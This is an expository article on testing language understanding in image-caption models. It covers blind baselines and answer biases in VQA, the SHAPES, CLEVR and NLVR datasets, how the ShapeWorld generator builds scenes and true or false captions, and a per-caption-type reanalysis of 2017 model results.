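# Generated scenes and controlled captions as tests of language understanding in image-caption models

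## What the tests ask, and why their scenes are generated

Image-caption models are neural networks that take a picture and a piece of text and, for example, score how well they match or answer a question about the picture. One way to test how such a model handles language is caption agreement, in which the model decides whether a caption is true of an image. Many of these tests use generated scenes. A program makes up a list of objects with their shapes, colours and positions, and draws them. Because the list is an exact record of what the image contains, the tester can use it to work out whether any caption is true, and can change a caption in one respect at a time to see where the model goes wrong.

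Suppose a scene shows a green circle, a red square and a blue circle in a row, from left to right.

| Caption | Kind | True of the scene? |
|---|---|---|
| A red square is to the left of a blue circle. | plain description | yes |
| A red shape is to the left of a blue circle. | hypernym caption | yes |
| A green square is to the left of a blue circle. | changed colour | no |
| A red square is to the right of a blue circle. | swapped direction | no |

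The caption about a red shape uses a more general noun than necessary, but it is still true because every square is a shape. A model that has only linked the word "square" to a certain outline can get this caption wrong even if it gets the plain description right.

The green square caption is harder to reject than it looks, because the scene contains a green object and a square but no green square. A model has to keep track of which colour belongs to which object, an ability researchers call binding. The green circle is a distractor, an object that the caption does not describe but that a careless reader could confuse with one it does. Without the circle, a model could reject the caption just because nothing in the image is green, so the caption would not test binding.

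A model that only checks whether each object in a caption appears in the picture will accept the caption with the swapped direction, because the picture contains both a red square and a blue circle. The caption is false because of composition, the way its words combine. It places the square to the right of the blue circle, but the square is to the left. A model that ignores the word "blue" will also accept the caption, because the red square is to the right of the green circle.

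A model that pools the words of a caption and discards their order cannot distinguish "A red square is to the left of a blue circle" from "A blue circle is to the left of a red square". If the square is on the left, only the first is true, but the model must give both the same answer, so it gets one wrong. The same happens with the two sentences that use "right", so the model scores exactly 50% over all four, however well it recognises the objects.

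That 50% is also the chance level, the score that guessing would earn, provided half the captions are true. If 70 captions in every 100 are true, answering "true" every time earns 70%, so a score of 72% is very weak evidence of understanding. The data can also leak the answer in subtler ways. If every false caption and no true one contained the word "right", a model could answer correctly from that word alone. Researchers measure such leaks by training a blind baseline, a model that receives only the caption or only the image, because its score shows how well a model can do without comparing the two.

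Kuhnle and Copestake (2017) named the task "image caption agreement" in *ShapeWorld*, which presents a generator of flat coloured shapes. They chose it over asking models to write captions because nobody has to judge whether a caption is good. They also preferred it to open-ended questions, which many models of the time treated as a choice among the 1,000 or 3,000 most common answers.

### Photographs and the questions people asked about them

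Blind baselines did much to undermine trust in tests that used photographs. In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question and returns a short answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced the VQA Dataset, which became the standard collection. It has 204,721 photographs, 614,163 questions written by paid online workers, and ten answers per question from other workers. The researchers told the question writers to try to stump an imaginary smart robot, and to ask only questions that a person would need the image to answer.

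Seeing the image improved the models' accuracy by only about seven points. A network given only the question scored 50.4%, and the best model, given both the question and the image, scored 57.8%. Answering "yes" to every question scored 29.7%. People gained more than forty points from the image, scoring 83.3% with it and 40.8% when they had to guess without it. For some kinds of question, the image didn't help the models. On questions beginning "how many", their accuracy was 43.8% without the image and 40.3% with it.

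The blind network also beat the blind humans by almost ten points, so ordinary common sense cannot be the whole explanation. A similar gap appeared on DAQUAR, an earlier and smaller collection of questions about indoor photographs. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reports that, without the images, people answered 7.86% of the questions correctly and a language-only network answered 17.15%, while the best model with images reached 19.43%. The most likely explanation in both cases is that the networks had learned patterns specific to each set of questions.

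Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, measured those habits. In the VQA Dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that start "What sport is", and "2" is right for 39% of those that start "How many". A program that answers "yes" whenever a question begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87%. This is partly because the workers were looking at the photograph while they wrote, and people ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture when they can see one. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, found that "yes" alone answers 68% of yes/no questions correctly and that a language-only network gets more than 78% right.

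Models with access to the image also relied on these habits. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) gave three such models questions cut off partway. With half the question, the models gave the same answer as they did to the full question between 40% and 49% of the time. The researchers also asked the same question about many images. On 56% of the questions, the simplest model gave the same answer for at least half of the images. The two models with attention, a mechanism that weights some regions of the image over others, did so on 42% and 40%. In one example of a failure of composition, a model trained on cones and on green things, but not on green cones, could not name the colour of a green cone. The researchers add the fair caveat that this behaviour is in a sense correct, because training rewards a model for capturing the statistics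 of its data, and the behaviour reflects those statistics.

The obvious fix is to pair each question with two images that require different answers. Zhang and colleagues did this with clip-art scenes from the VQA collection, asking workers to change a scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. On the resulting pairs, the accuracy of language-only models fell to chance. Goyal and colleagues then tried the same approach with photographs. Since photographs are harder to edit, workers were shown 24 similar ones and asked to pick one for which the question had a different answer.

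The dataset has to balance P(A|Q), the frequency of each answer A given the question Q. Balancing only P(A), the overall frequency of each answer, can make "yes" and "no" equally common across the dataset and still leave "yes" as the answer to 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock".

On the paired photographs, the accuracy of the 2016 VQA competition winner fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and that of the language-only model fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. After retraining on the new data, the winner reached 59.1% and the language-only model 43.0%. The gap between them had widened from about 12 points to 16, which improved the test, but a model could still get most of its score without the image. The available photographs also limited the pairing. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable partner among the 24 candidates, sometimes because suitable photographs are rare, such as one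 in which the banana is not yellow.

### SHAPES, CLEVR and NLVR

A program that generates scenes can draw a blue banana as easily as a yellow one. Between 2015 and 2017, three groups built datasets on this principle. The datasets differ mainly in how much of their language is also generated by a program.

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) noted in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* that questions about photographs rarely need more than one or two facts from the image and rarely involve distractor objects. Their example of a question with distractors is "is there a blue house", asked of an image with a red house and a blue car. Their SHAPES dataset has 15,616 images of simple arrangements of coloured shapes, 64 for each of its 244 yes/no questions. Each question includes two to four attributes, object types or relationships.

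They built SHAPES to test a network that assembles itself from parts according to the grammar of the question. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one part marks the red regions of the image and another marks the circles. A third shifts the circle marks upwards, a fourth keeps whatever overlaps with the red regions, and a fifth checks whether anything remains. This network scored 90.6%, compared with 63.0% for always giving the more common answer and 65.3% for a conventional network that reads the question as a string of words. On questions that need five or six parts, the conventional network scored exactly the same as always giving the more common answer (62.5% and 61.7% respectively), so it had apparently learned something useful only about the shorter questions. The modular network reached 89.7% on the six-part questions even when its training set contained none of them.

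*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is much larger, with 100,000 images. It is named after Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Each image is a 3D rendering of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, which come in two sizes, eight colours and two materials, shiny metal and matte rubber. The objects never intersect, each is at least partly visible, and their centres are kept slightly apart so that "left" and "behind" are unambiguous. To decide which of two objects is behind the other, the program projects the camera's viewing direction on to the ground and compares how far along that line each object lies.

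A program also writes the 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are distinct. Each question corresponds to a short chain of operations that the computer can run on the list of objects. To answer "How many red things are there?", it takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. The wording comes from templates, which people helped to rephrase. The generator discards questions that have no definite answer and questions that include unnecessary details. For example, "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no definite answer if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, and the mention of the sphere is unnecessary if the scene has only one cube. The generator also discards questions to keep the answers roughly even within each template family.

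The original baselines did poorly overall. *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (2017) reports the CLEVR study's scores as 41.8% for giving the most common answer to each type of question, 52.3% for a plain network with both image and question, and 92.6% for people. *DDRprog* (2018) re-ran the baselines and got slightly different scores, with 47.0% for a question-only network, 54.3% for the plain network with the image, and 69.8% for one with attention. In both sets of results, a plain network gained little from the image.

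The chains of operations let Johnson and colleagues sort these scores by what a question demands. Some of the results bear directly on the captions for the red square:

- **Word order.** On questions such as "Are there fewer cubes than red things?", a model that averages the word vectors of the question did no better than chance. Averaging mixes up the words for the two groups, so the model cannot tell which group should be the smaller.
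- **Direction.** Many questions about relative position have a shortcut. If there is only one purple cube in the lower half of the image, a model can find "a purple cube that is in front of the yellow metal sphere" without looking for the sphere. With such questions removed, the attention model did markedly worse at naming attributes, and on questions about whether an object exists no model beat the commonest answer.
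- **Binding.** In one version of the training scenes, cubes came only in gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders only in red, green, purple or cyan, while spheres came in every colour. The test scenes then switched the colours of cubes and cylinders. Asked for the colour of a cube or cylinder, the attention model fell from 85% to 51%.

In that last experiment, a pairing such as "red cube" is a withheld combination, which means that training includes red things and cubes but never a red cube. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, lists the split as CLEVR-CoGenT. The attention model struggled to name a colour it had never seen on that shape in training. But when asked for the *material* of the same recoloured objects, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%, so it could still pick out a red metal cube and recognise metal.

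Not every diagnosis held up so well. All the original models scored about 50% when they had to say whether two objects shared an attribute, and Johnson and colleagues suggested that the attention mechanism could not attend to two objects at once. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports a follow-up that changed only the final stage of the attention model, using two extra layers where there had been a single linear step. Accuracy on comparing shapes rose from 50.9% to 69.7%. The weak final stage therefore explained at least part of the failure, which the controlled test had located precisely without establishing its cause.

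CLEVR's questions are regular, as one would expect of questions built from templates. Suhr, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning*, kept the generated images but had people write the sentences. Their dataset, usually called NLVR, has 92,244 pairs of a sentence and an image but only 3,962 different sentences, so each sentence appears with about 23 images on average. Some images show scattered objects and others show towers of blocks. The model must say whether the sentence is true or false of the image, which is effectively the caption-agreement task. To judge a typical sentence, "There is a box with 3 items of all 3 different colors", it must count objects and compare them across a whole set, and a template-writer would be unlikely to choose that wording. Suhr and colleagues tested several models and concluded that the data strongly challenged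 all of them. Using human wording gives testers less control, because they can no longer vary a sentence one word at a time and know from its construction what has changed.

### Testing one ability at a time

Kuhnle (2020), in *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, traces much of the trouble with the VQA Dataset to a confusion between two purposes. One is to measure success in an application, such as recognising speech. Data from that application is then appropriate, and a gain of a point or two may be worthwhile. The other is to find out whether a model has a particular ability. To test whether it can count, for example, one would draw pictures with known numbers of objects, add distractors, compare neighbouring numbers, and look at the pattern of mistakes. Hardly anyone would instead gather photographs from the web, ask strangers for questions about them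 and keep those that begin "How many".

The analogy for this second purpose is the unit test, a small check that programmers write for a single function of a larger program. It runs the function on awkward inputs as well as likely ones, and the function passes or fails. A model that can count should come close to 100% on a clean counting test. If it gets 75%, it has probably found some partial substitute for counting, and the next test should be designed to find that substitute. Kuhnle admits that the analogy has limits. Language has no obvious smallest unit, and one can always split "counting" further, by the arrangement of the objects or the number of distractors.

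There is decent evidence that the VQA Dataset was bad at showing how models' abilities differed. In the two years after its release, researchers proposed models with quite different additions: attention, memory, networks assembled from modules, and new ways to merge image and text. Their scores rose along much the same curve. It would be odd if such different ideas had all improved the same abilities by the same amount, and Kuhnle concludes that the overall score could not distinguish between them.

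A long-standing objection to generated scenes is that success on them may not carry over to photographs. *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022), a survey of datasets, raises it about CLEVR, whose images lack the lighting, variety of objects and ambiguity of real ones, and whose questions are unlike those users would ask. The NLVR group came to a similar view of its own dataset and moved on to photographs, writing in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language* (2018) that synthetic resources "only partially reflect the challenges of language and vision". Johnson and colleagues had said from the start that a system hand-built with the rules of the CLEVR world might do well there and be useless anywhere else.

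Kuhnle's partial answer is that the photographic datasets are not so natural either. People took those pictures because they were pretty or funny, and paid workers in a hurry wrote questions whose answers nobody needed. That weakens the case for photographs as a neutral standard, but it doesn't show that a model which passes on coloured shapes will pass on a street scene. Kuhnle concedes that it may not, and blames this mostly on tests that specify an ability so loosely that a model can pass with a simpler one, as when models could pass by finding the purple cube in the lower half of the image, without understanding "in front of".

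Andreas and colleagues wrote when they released SHAPES that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for robust question answering. That seems right, and it makes failures more informative than successes. A model that cannot tell left from right among three clean shapes is unlikely to manage it in a crowded kitchen. But a failure is evidence of poor language understanding only if the model had accurate visual information about the scene. The CLEVR baselines may not have met this condition. Johnson and colleagues took the image features from a network trained on photographs, which they left unchanged, and they suspected that those features held little information useful for counting. Some of the low scores on "how many" questions may therefore have had little to do with language.

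## 2017: How ShapeWorld makes a scene, a true caption and a false one

ShapeWorld is a program that generates images of coloured shapes and pairs each one with a true or a false caption. Kuhnle and Copestake released it with their 2017 paper, and Kuhnle kept changing it until the 2020 thesis. In both the 2017 and 2020 versions, the program first generates a scene, then writes a caption in a formal notation, checks the caption against the scene and translates it into English. The model under test receives only the image and the English sentence.

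### Making the scene

The 2017 version gives each object one of eight shapes (square, rectangle, triangle, pentagon, cross, circle, semicircle or ellipse) and one of seven colours (red, green, blue, yellow, magenta, cyan or white). It also picks a position, a size and an angle at random, and varies the shade so that one red object may be darker than another. Rectangles and ellipses have one side two to three times as long as the other, so that they aren't mistaken for squares and circles. If a new object would collide with one already in place, the program rejects it and tries again. It then draws the objects on a black background of 64 by 64 pixels and adds a little random noise.

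Captions in this version refer only to shape, colour and position, so changes in size, angle, shade and noise alter the picture but not which captions are true of it.

Kuhnle and Copestake's poster about the system, *Artificial microworlds and deep linguistic processing for evaluating language understanding*, gives a complete scene with five objects. Positions run from 0 to 1, and x increases from left to right.

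| Object | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| yellow cross | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| red cross | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| yellow pentagon | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| red circle | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| yellow cross | 0.92 | 0.73 |

### What the words mean

To decide whether a caption is true, the program needs a rule for each word. The rules come from formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that describes a sentence's meaning by the conditions that make it true. An adjective or noun filters the list of objects in the scene. In the table below, W is that list, ∃ means "there is at least one", ∧ means "and", and # means "the number of".

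| Expression | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| red | {a ∈ W : colour(a) = red} | Keep the red objects. |
| red square | {a ∈ W : colour(a) = red ∧ shape(a) = square} | Keep the objects that are both red and square. |
| There is a red square. | ∃a ∈ W : colour(a) = red ∧ shape(a) = square | At least one object passes both filters. |
| to the left of a circle | {a ∈ W : ∃b ∈ W, shape(b) = circle ∧ x(a) < x(b)} | Keep the objects that have a circle somewhere to their right. |
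| Most squares are green. | #{a ∈ W : shape(a) = square ∧ colour(a) = green} / #{a ∈ W : shape(a) = square} > 1/2 | More than half of the squares are green. |

The rule for "left" only compares two coordinates, following the rule for "above" in *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017).

Because the rules combine, a few of them cover a very large number of captions. The same companion paper derives "A pentagon is above a green ellipse, and no blue shape is an ellipse" from the rules for its parts, without a separate rule for the whole sentence.

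The word "shape" sets no condition, so if "There is a red square" is true, it stays true when "shape" replaces "square". It also stays true without "red", and ShapeWorld treats both changes as making the caption more general. In other kinds of sentence, removing a condition can make a true caption false. For example, "No shape is a red triangle" can be true of a scene in which "No shape is red" is false.

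Kuhnle and Copestake (2018) point out in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models* that "some" and "every" can be defined with conditions on individual objects, whereas "most" requires a comparison between two sets. For example, "Most squares are green" can be defined as true when the green squares outnumber the squares that are not green, so it is false if there are two of each. First-order logic, the standard logic of "there is" and "for all", cannot express this condition, so a network may also have to process "most" differently from "some" and "every".

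### From the meaning to an English sentence

The program stores the meaning of a caption as a graph, in a notation called Dependency Minimal Recursion Semantics. The nodes stand for words, and the arrows run from a word to whatever it applies to. In the graph for "A square is red", one arrow runs from "red" to "square" and another from "a" to "square".

In *ShapeWorld for automatic language generation in a closed-world domain* (Kuhnle, 2017), each expression in the vocabulary has its own small piece of graph. The piece for "red" has an open node where a noun can go, and the piece for "to the left of" already contains nodes for "to", "the" and "left". The program joins the pieces by merging their open nodes.

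ShapeWorld then turns the finished graph into a sentence using the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-built set of rules by the linguist Dan Flickinger. According to Kuhnle, the grammar covers about 80% of Wikipedia. A separate program, the Answer Constraint Engine, uses the rules to find a sentence with the required meaning. The grammar handles details such as the plural in "most squares are". ShapeWorld also simplifies some graphs beforehand, for example by changing "is a red shape" to "is red".

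SHAPES and CLEVR use wording designed only for those datasets. Kuhnle and Copestake argue that the grammar makes it easy to add new kinds of caption and even new languages. They are probably right, but the 2017 captions hardly needed it, since a few templates could have produced "There is a red square" just as well. Kuhnle had planned to add rules that would rephrase captions for variety, but left them out because the simple wording already gave interesting results. A correct grammar can also produce unnatural English, such as the caption "A circle is a yellow circle" in one of the thesis's worked examples.

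### Making the caption false

The 2017 version has two ways to produce a false caption. One is to change a true caption. With the five-object scene above, the process could go like this:

1. The program selects the pattern for two objects and a relation. It fills in the pentagon and the circle, whose x positions are 0.15 and 0.80, and gets the meaning of "A yellow pentagon is to the left of a red circle", which is true.
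2. It replaces "left" with "right".
3. It checks the new caption against the whole scene. There is only one yellow pentagon and only one red circle, and 0.15 is not greater than 0.80, so the caption is false.
4. It passes the changed graph to the grammar, which returns "A yellow pentagon is to the right of a red circle."
5. It outputs the image, the sentence and the label "false".

Step 3 is necessary because a caption changed to make it false can still be true of other objects in the scene. "A red cross is to the left of a yellow cross" is true because the red cross is at 0.49 and a yellow cross is at 0.92. Replacing "left" with "right" gives another true caption if we compare only the coordinates, because a second yellow cross is at 0.47, very slightly to the left of the red one.

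Changing a colour or shape can also produce a caption that is meant to be false but turns out true. For a description such as "red circle", the program picks an object, reads off its shape and colour, and changes one or both to make a false caption. It then randomly drops some of the words to make the description more general. If it changes "red circle" to "yellow circle" and then drops "circle", the result is "yellow shape", which fits three objects in the scene. A final check catches such cases.

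The other way is to keep the caption and change the scene. The program samples two scenes, writes a caption that is true of one and draws the other. In Kuhnle and Copestake's example, the caption is "There is a red triangle", and the image shows a green triangle, a red cross, a red square and two circles. Rejecting that caption requires binding color to shape, because the image contains both something red and a triangle. But the scene is random, and another one might contain nothing red at all. Changing the caption gives the tester much more control over the mistake.

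### The kinds of caption and the errors they detect

After training a model on a mixture of captions, Kuhnle and Copestake used that control to generate one kind of caption at a time and measure the model's accuracy on each. In the table below, the first five captions are paired with an image of a single red circle, and the others with the five-object scene.

| Kind of caption | Example | True? | Error it can detect |
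|---|---|---|---|
| No hypernym | There is a red circle. | yes | failing to recognise an object from its full description |
| Only hypernyms | There is a red shape. | yes | treating "red circle" as a single label, so that half of it means nothing |
| Changed shape | There is a red cross. | no | judging by colour alone |
| Changed colour | There is a green circle. | no | judging by shape alone |
| Changed both | There is a green cross. | no | accepting a caption when nothing in it fits |
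| Random attribute | There is a cyan circle. | no | overlooking one wrong word when the rest fits |
| Random attribute from another object in the scene | There is a yellow circle. | no | looking for "yellow" and "circle" separately, without binding |
| Random attribute in the first description | A green pentagon is to the left of a red circle. | no | ignoring the first object |
| Random attribute in the second description | A yellow pentagon is to the left of a cyan circle. | no | ignoring the second object |
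| Swapped direction | A yellow pentagon is to the right of a red circle. | no | checking that the objects are present but not how they are arranged |

The captions that mention a cyan circle and a yellow circle both give the circle the wrong colour. Nothing in the scene is cyan, so a model can reject the first caption by colour alone. Three other objects are yellow and act as distractors, so only the second caption tests binding, which is whether the model matches the colour to the right object.

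A high score on one kind of false caption proves little by itself, because a model that always answers "false" would also get one. The best comparisons are between captions that differ in only one way, such as the plain description of the red circle and its hypernym version.

### The four datasets

Kuhnle and Copestake built four datasets with the generator, each for a different ability:

- **OneShape** shows a single object. Its captions, such as "There is a blue rectangle" and "There is a yellow shape", test whether a model can connect words with a shape and a colour.
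- **MultiShape** uses the same kind of caption with several objects in the image, so the model has to find out whether any one of them fits the whole description.
- **Spatial** adds relations between objects, namely left, right, above and below. An example is "A white circle is above a pentagon."
- **Quantification** is about how many objects fit. It uses "no", "the", "a", "two", "most" and "all", as in "Two blue shapes are pentagons." Here "two" means at least two, so that caption stays true if there are three blue pentagons.

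ShapeWorld deliberately leaves some combinations of shape and colour out of the training images. Eight shapes and seven colours make 56 combinations, of which 50 appear in training. The red square, green triangle and blue circle first appear in the validation images, which researchers use to check progress, and the yellow rectangle, cyan ellipse and magenta cross first appear in the test images. OneShape, MultiShape and Spatial all withhold the same six combinations from training.

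Two datasets also withhold certain numbers of objects.

| Dataset | Objects in training images | In validation images | In test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiShape | 1, 2, 3 or 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Quantification | 3, 4, 5 or 7 | 6 | 8 |

In both cases, the validation number lies between numbers used in training, while the test number is larger than any of them. A model could do well on validation and still fail on images more crowded than any in training.

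The withheld combinations are a fairly easy test. Each of the six shapes involved is missing only one colour, so a model that has never seen a red square has seen squares in the other six colours and red on the other seven shapes. In the CLEVR split described earlier, training cubes came in only four of the eight colours. Failure on ShapeWorld's combinations would therefore count heavily against a model, but success would show only that it can fill a small gap in a nearly complete set.

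Kuhnle and Copestake state that Spatial's captions, unlike many of CLEVR's questions, almost always require a model to relate two objects. That may be too strong, because a model can often judge direction correctly from the position of one object. Suppose a caption places a red circle to the right of a pentagon, and a model answers "true" only if the circle is in the right half of the image. If there is one of each and the positions are random, the model will judge the direction correctly about 75% of the time. If x runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, an object at x has a chance x of being to the right of another randomly placed object, and x averages 0.75 over the right half. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the left half. A model would need to score well above 75% on direction before one could conclude that it was comparing positions.

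Each dataset is a set of instructions to the generator, which can keep producing new images. In the 2017 experiments, each model trained on 640,000 image-caption pairs (5,000 steps of 128 pairs) without any exact repeats. Memorising individual pairs therefore did not help, but a model could still learn any regularities in how the generator chose its captions.

### The ambiguous cases and other later changes

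The 2017 papers describe captions as either true or false. By May 2018, *Synthetic data for Visual Question Answering* (Kuhnle, 2018) listed three truth values among the system's design choices, and the thesis describes them in full. A caption can be true, false or ambiguous, and the program discards every ambiguous image-caption pair.

To make this work, the thesis version gives most expressions two rules, one for when an object clearly fits and one for when it clearly does not. For "red" the two rules are simple opposites. For "to the left of", there is a gap between them. Take an object a and a reference object b, and let ε be a small minimum distance:

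- a is clearly to the left of b if x(b) − x(a) > max(ε, |y(a) − y(b)|). In words, b must be further right by more than the minimum distance, and the horizontal gap must be larger than the vertical one.
- a is clearly not to the left of b if x(b) − x(a) < −ε. In words, a must be further right than b by more than the minimum distance.

A caption such as "A yellow cross is to the left of a red cross" is true if at least one pair of matching objects clearly satisfies it, false if every pair clearly fails, and ambiguous otherwise. In the five-object scene, the yellow cross at 0.92 clearly fails because it is well to the right of the red cross. The one at 0.47 is to the left of the red cross, but only by 0.02, or little more than a pixel. The vertical gap is 0.37, so most people would say that it is above or below the red cross, not to the left of it. Under the 2017 rule, which has no safety margin,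 the caption is true. With the margin, this pair is borderline, so the caption is ambiguous and the program discards it.

The same caution applies to "most". Suppose a scene has three squares, one clearly to the left of the only circle, one clearly not, and one borderline. If the borderline square doesn't count as being to the left, one square in three is; if it does, two in three are. "Most squares are to the left of a circle" is therefore neither clearly true nor clearly false. For a caption whose parts are joined by "and", the program assigns each part 1 if it is true, 0 if ambiguous and −1 if false, then gives the caption the lowest of these values. One false part therefore makes the whole caption false, even if another part is ambiguous.

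The margin makes the labels more trustworthy, because a model no longer loses points over a one-pixel difference. It also excludes the cases on which people might disagree, so a good score on "left" applies only to clear arrangements. Kuhnle chose a generous margin and did not base it on experiments with people.

Several other parts of the generator also changed.

| Feature | 2017 version | Thesis version |
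|---|---|---|
| Colours in the experiments | seven, including white | seven, with grey in place of white |
| Overlapping objects | none | none in some datasets, up to 25% of a shape hidden in others |
| False captions | a changed caption or a different scene | a changed caption, usually with one detail altered |
| Spatial relations | left, right, above, below | also behind, in front of, closer to and farther from |
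| Quantities | no, the, a, two, most, all | zero to five and several fractions, with additions such as "at least" |
| Withheld combinations | three for validation and three for testing | thirteen, all for testing |
| Training data | new pairs throughout | 500,000 stored pairs, used repeatedly |

The larger set of withheld combinations is a harder test. During training, pentagons appear in only three of the seven colours, and grey appears on only four of the eight shapes. Withholding more combinations also created a problem, because false training captions could still mention combinations that the images never showed. Kuhnle found that a text-only baseline had learned to label such captions false.

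The thesis version rejects captions that are true or false whatever the image shows, such as "A square is a square". To reduce bias, it also chooses more of the caption before using the scene. It can run the grammar in reverse to parse an English sentence and check it against a scene.

ShapeWorld also gained new types of spatial caption. *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2019) distinguishes three of them. "A square is to the left of a circle" states a spatial relation directly. "The lower cross is green" uses the relation to pick out one of exactly two crosses, and "The leftmost circle is gray" uses it to pick out one of two or more circles. In the last two types, the relation identifies the object, and the caption is true or false depending on that object's colour.

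## 2017: What the first models got right and wrong, by type of caption

Kuhnle and Copestake tested ten neural networks on the four datasets, most of them based on the visual question answering systems of the time. They trained each network from scratch, including the part that processes the image, for 5,000 steps and then measured its accuracy on each type of caption.

The networks are small. Three layers, with only about 24,000 adjustable weights, turn the image into an 8 by 8 grid with 64 numbers in each cell. Another part represents each word as 32 numbers and, in most of the models, combines the words into a single list of 64 numbers. The last part merges image and caption and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which should be close to 1 if the caption is true.

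Kuhnle and Copestake give detailed results for four of the ten:

- LSTM-only is a blind baseline. It reads the words of the caption in order and never receives the image.
- CNN+LSTM:Mult reads the caption in the same way and merges it with the image by multiplying the two lists of numbers, entry by entry.
- HCA-par and HCA-alt use co-attention, a method from *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering* (2016). The words affect how much weight each region of the image gets, and the image affects how much weight each word gets. HCA-par works out both sets of weights at once, and HCA-alt works them out in turn.

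Of the other six models, one behaved like CNN+LSTM:Mult and five did no better than LSTM-only, even though three of those five received both the image and the caption with its words in order. One of those three differed from CNN+LSTM:Mult only in adding the two lists of numbers instead of multiplying them. Kuhnle and Copestake list the merging operation among the choices that mattered in their experiments.

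Poor image recognition can't explain most of the failures. When Kuhnle and Copestake trained the image network to name shapes and colours, it was right about 98% of the time. Poor recognition could still explain failures in the CLEVR baselines, whose image features came from a network trained on photographs. The 98% result is weaker evidence about position, which the naming task did not require.

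### Left, right, above and below

The Spatial results best show why the breakdown is necessary. The figures below are accuracies on newly generated scenes of the kind used in training. Accuracies on validation and test scenes are similar, except that LSTM-only accepts fewer of the full descriptions in the test set.

| Type of caption | Correct answer | LSTM-only | CNN+LSTM:Mult | HCA-par |
|---|---|---|---|---|
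| All captions | | 52% | 57% | 63% |
| No hypernym | true | 85% | 45% | 83% |
| Only hypernyms | true | 95% | 4% | 60% |
| Swapped direction | false | 11% | 98% | 36% |
| Random attribute in the first description | false | 13% | 87% | 69% |
| Random attribute in the second description | false | 15% | 88% | 69% |

CNN+LSTM:Mult mostly answers "false", whether or not the caption is true. It rejects 98% of the captions with a swapped direction, but also 96% of the hypernym captions, all of which are true, and more than half of the true captions without hypernyms. Its high score on swapped directions is therefore not good evidence that it understands "left" and "right".

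The overall score of 57% hides this. The model's accuracy on the three kinds of false caption averages 91%. If half of all the captions are true, and the model gets a share t of those right, then

(91% + t) / 2 = 57%, so t = 23%.

The two rows for true captions average 24.5%, which is close enough. Kuhnle and Copestake do not state that true and false captions were equally common, but the assumption fits their other results well. On OneShape, averaging the true and false rows this way comes within a point of the overall training score for each of the four models. Under this assumption, answering "false" every time would score 50%, only seven points less than CNN+LSTM:Mult.

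LSTM-only, which has no access to the image, tends instead to accept captions. It accepts 95% of the hypernym captions, more than any of the three models with access to the image, and 89% of the captions with a swapped direction.

So a score on one kind of false caption means little without the score on true captions that are otherwise alike.

HCA-par accepts 31% of the captions with a random attribute, 64% of those with a swapped direction, and between 60% and 83% of the true ones. It therefore uses the words for colour and shape but largely ignores the word for direction.

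With the random attributes set aside, HCA-par correctly judges about 71.5% of true captions and 36% of swapped ones, an average of 54%. A model could judge about 75% of directions correctly just by checking which half of the image an object is in (see the previous section), so HCA-par had not learned even this shortcut.

The same calculation gives CNN+LSTM:Mult 61%, which is harder to interpret. The model accepts only 2% of the swapped captions. If most of those contain hypernyms, the right comparison is with the true hypernym captions, of which it accepts 4%, and the difference is negligible. If most are full descriptions, the right comparison is with the true full descriptions, of which it accepts 45%, and the model must have learned something about direction. Kuhnle and Copestake do not give the proportions, so their results don't show whether it did. Finding out would require testing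 the model on each true caption and the reversed version of that same caption.

The paper's text and table also disagree slightly. The text gives 60% as the best Spatial score, but in the table HCA-par has 63% on training scenes, 65% on validation and 64% on test. More oddly, the rows for HCA-alt average about 64% on training scenes, but its overall score there is 54%. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion that the models essentially failed to learn spatial relations, since 65% is still a poor score, but both are reasons not to rely on differences of a few points.

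### Separating understanding from a habit of answering

Signal-detection theory is a standard way to measure separately how well a model tells true captions from false ones and how readily it answers "true". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes an observer who weighs the evidence and gives a positive answer whenever it exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity measures how far apart the evidence is for true and false captions, and the criterion is the position of the threshold.

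Let H be the share of true captions that a model accepts and F the share of false captions that it accepts. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the model accepts true and false captions equally often. A positive c means that it leans towards "false", and a negative c that it leans towards "true".

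Neither quantity appears in the 2017 paper, but both can be calculated from its Spatial figures if the different kinds of true caption are weighted equally, and the different kinds of false caption are too.

| Model | True captions accepted (H) | False captions accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-only | 90% | 87% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| CNN+LSTM:Mult | 24.5% | 9% | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| HCA-par | 71.5% | 42% | 0.77 | −0.18 |

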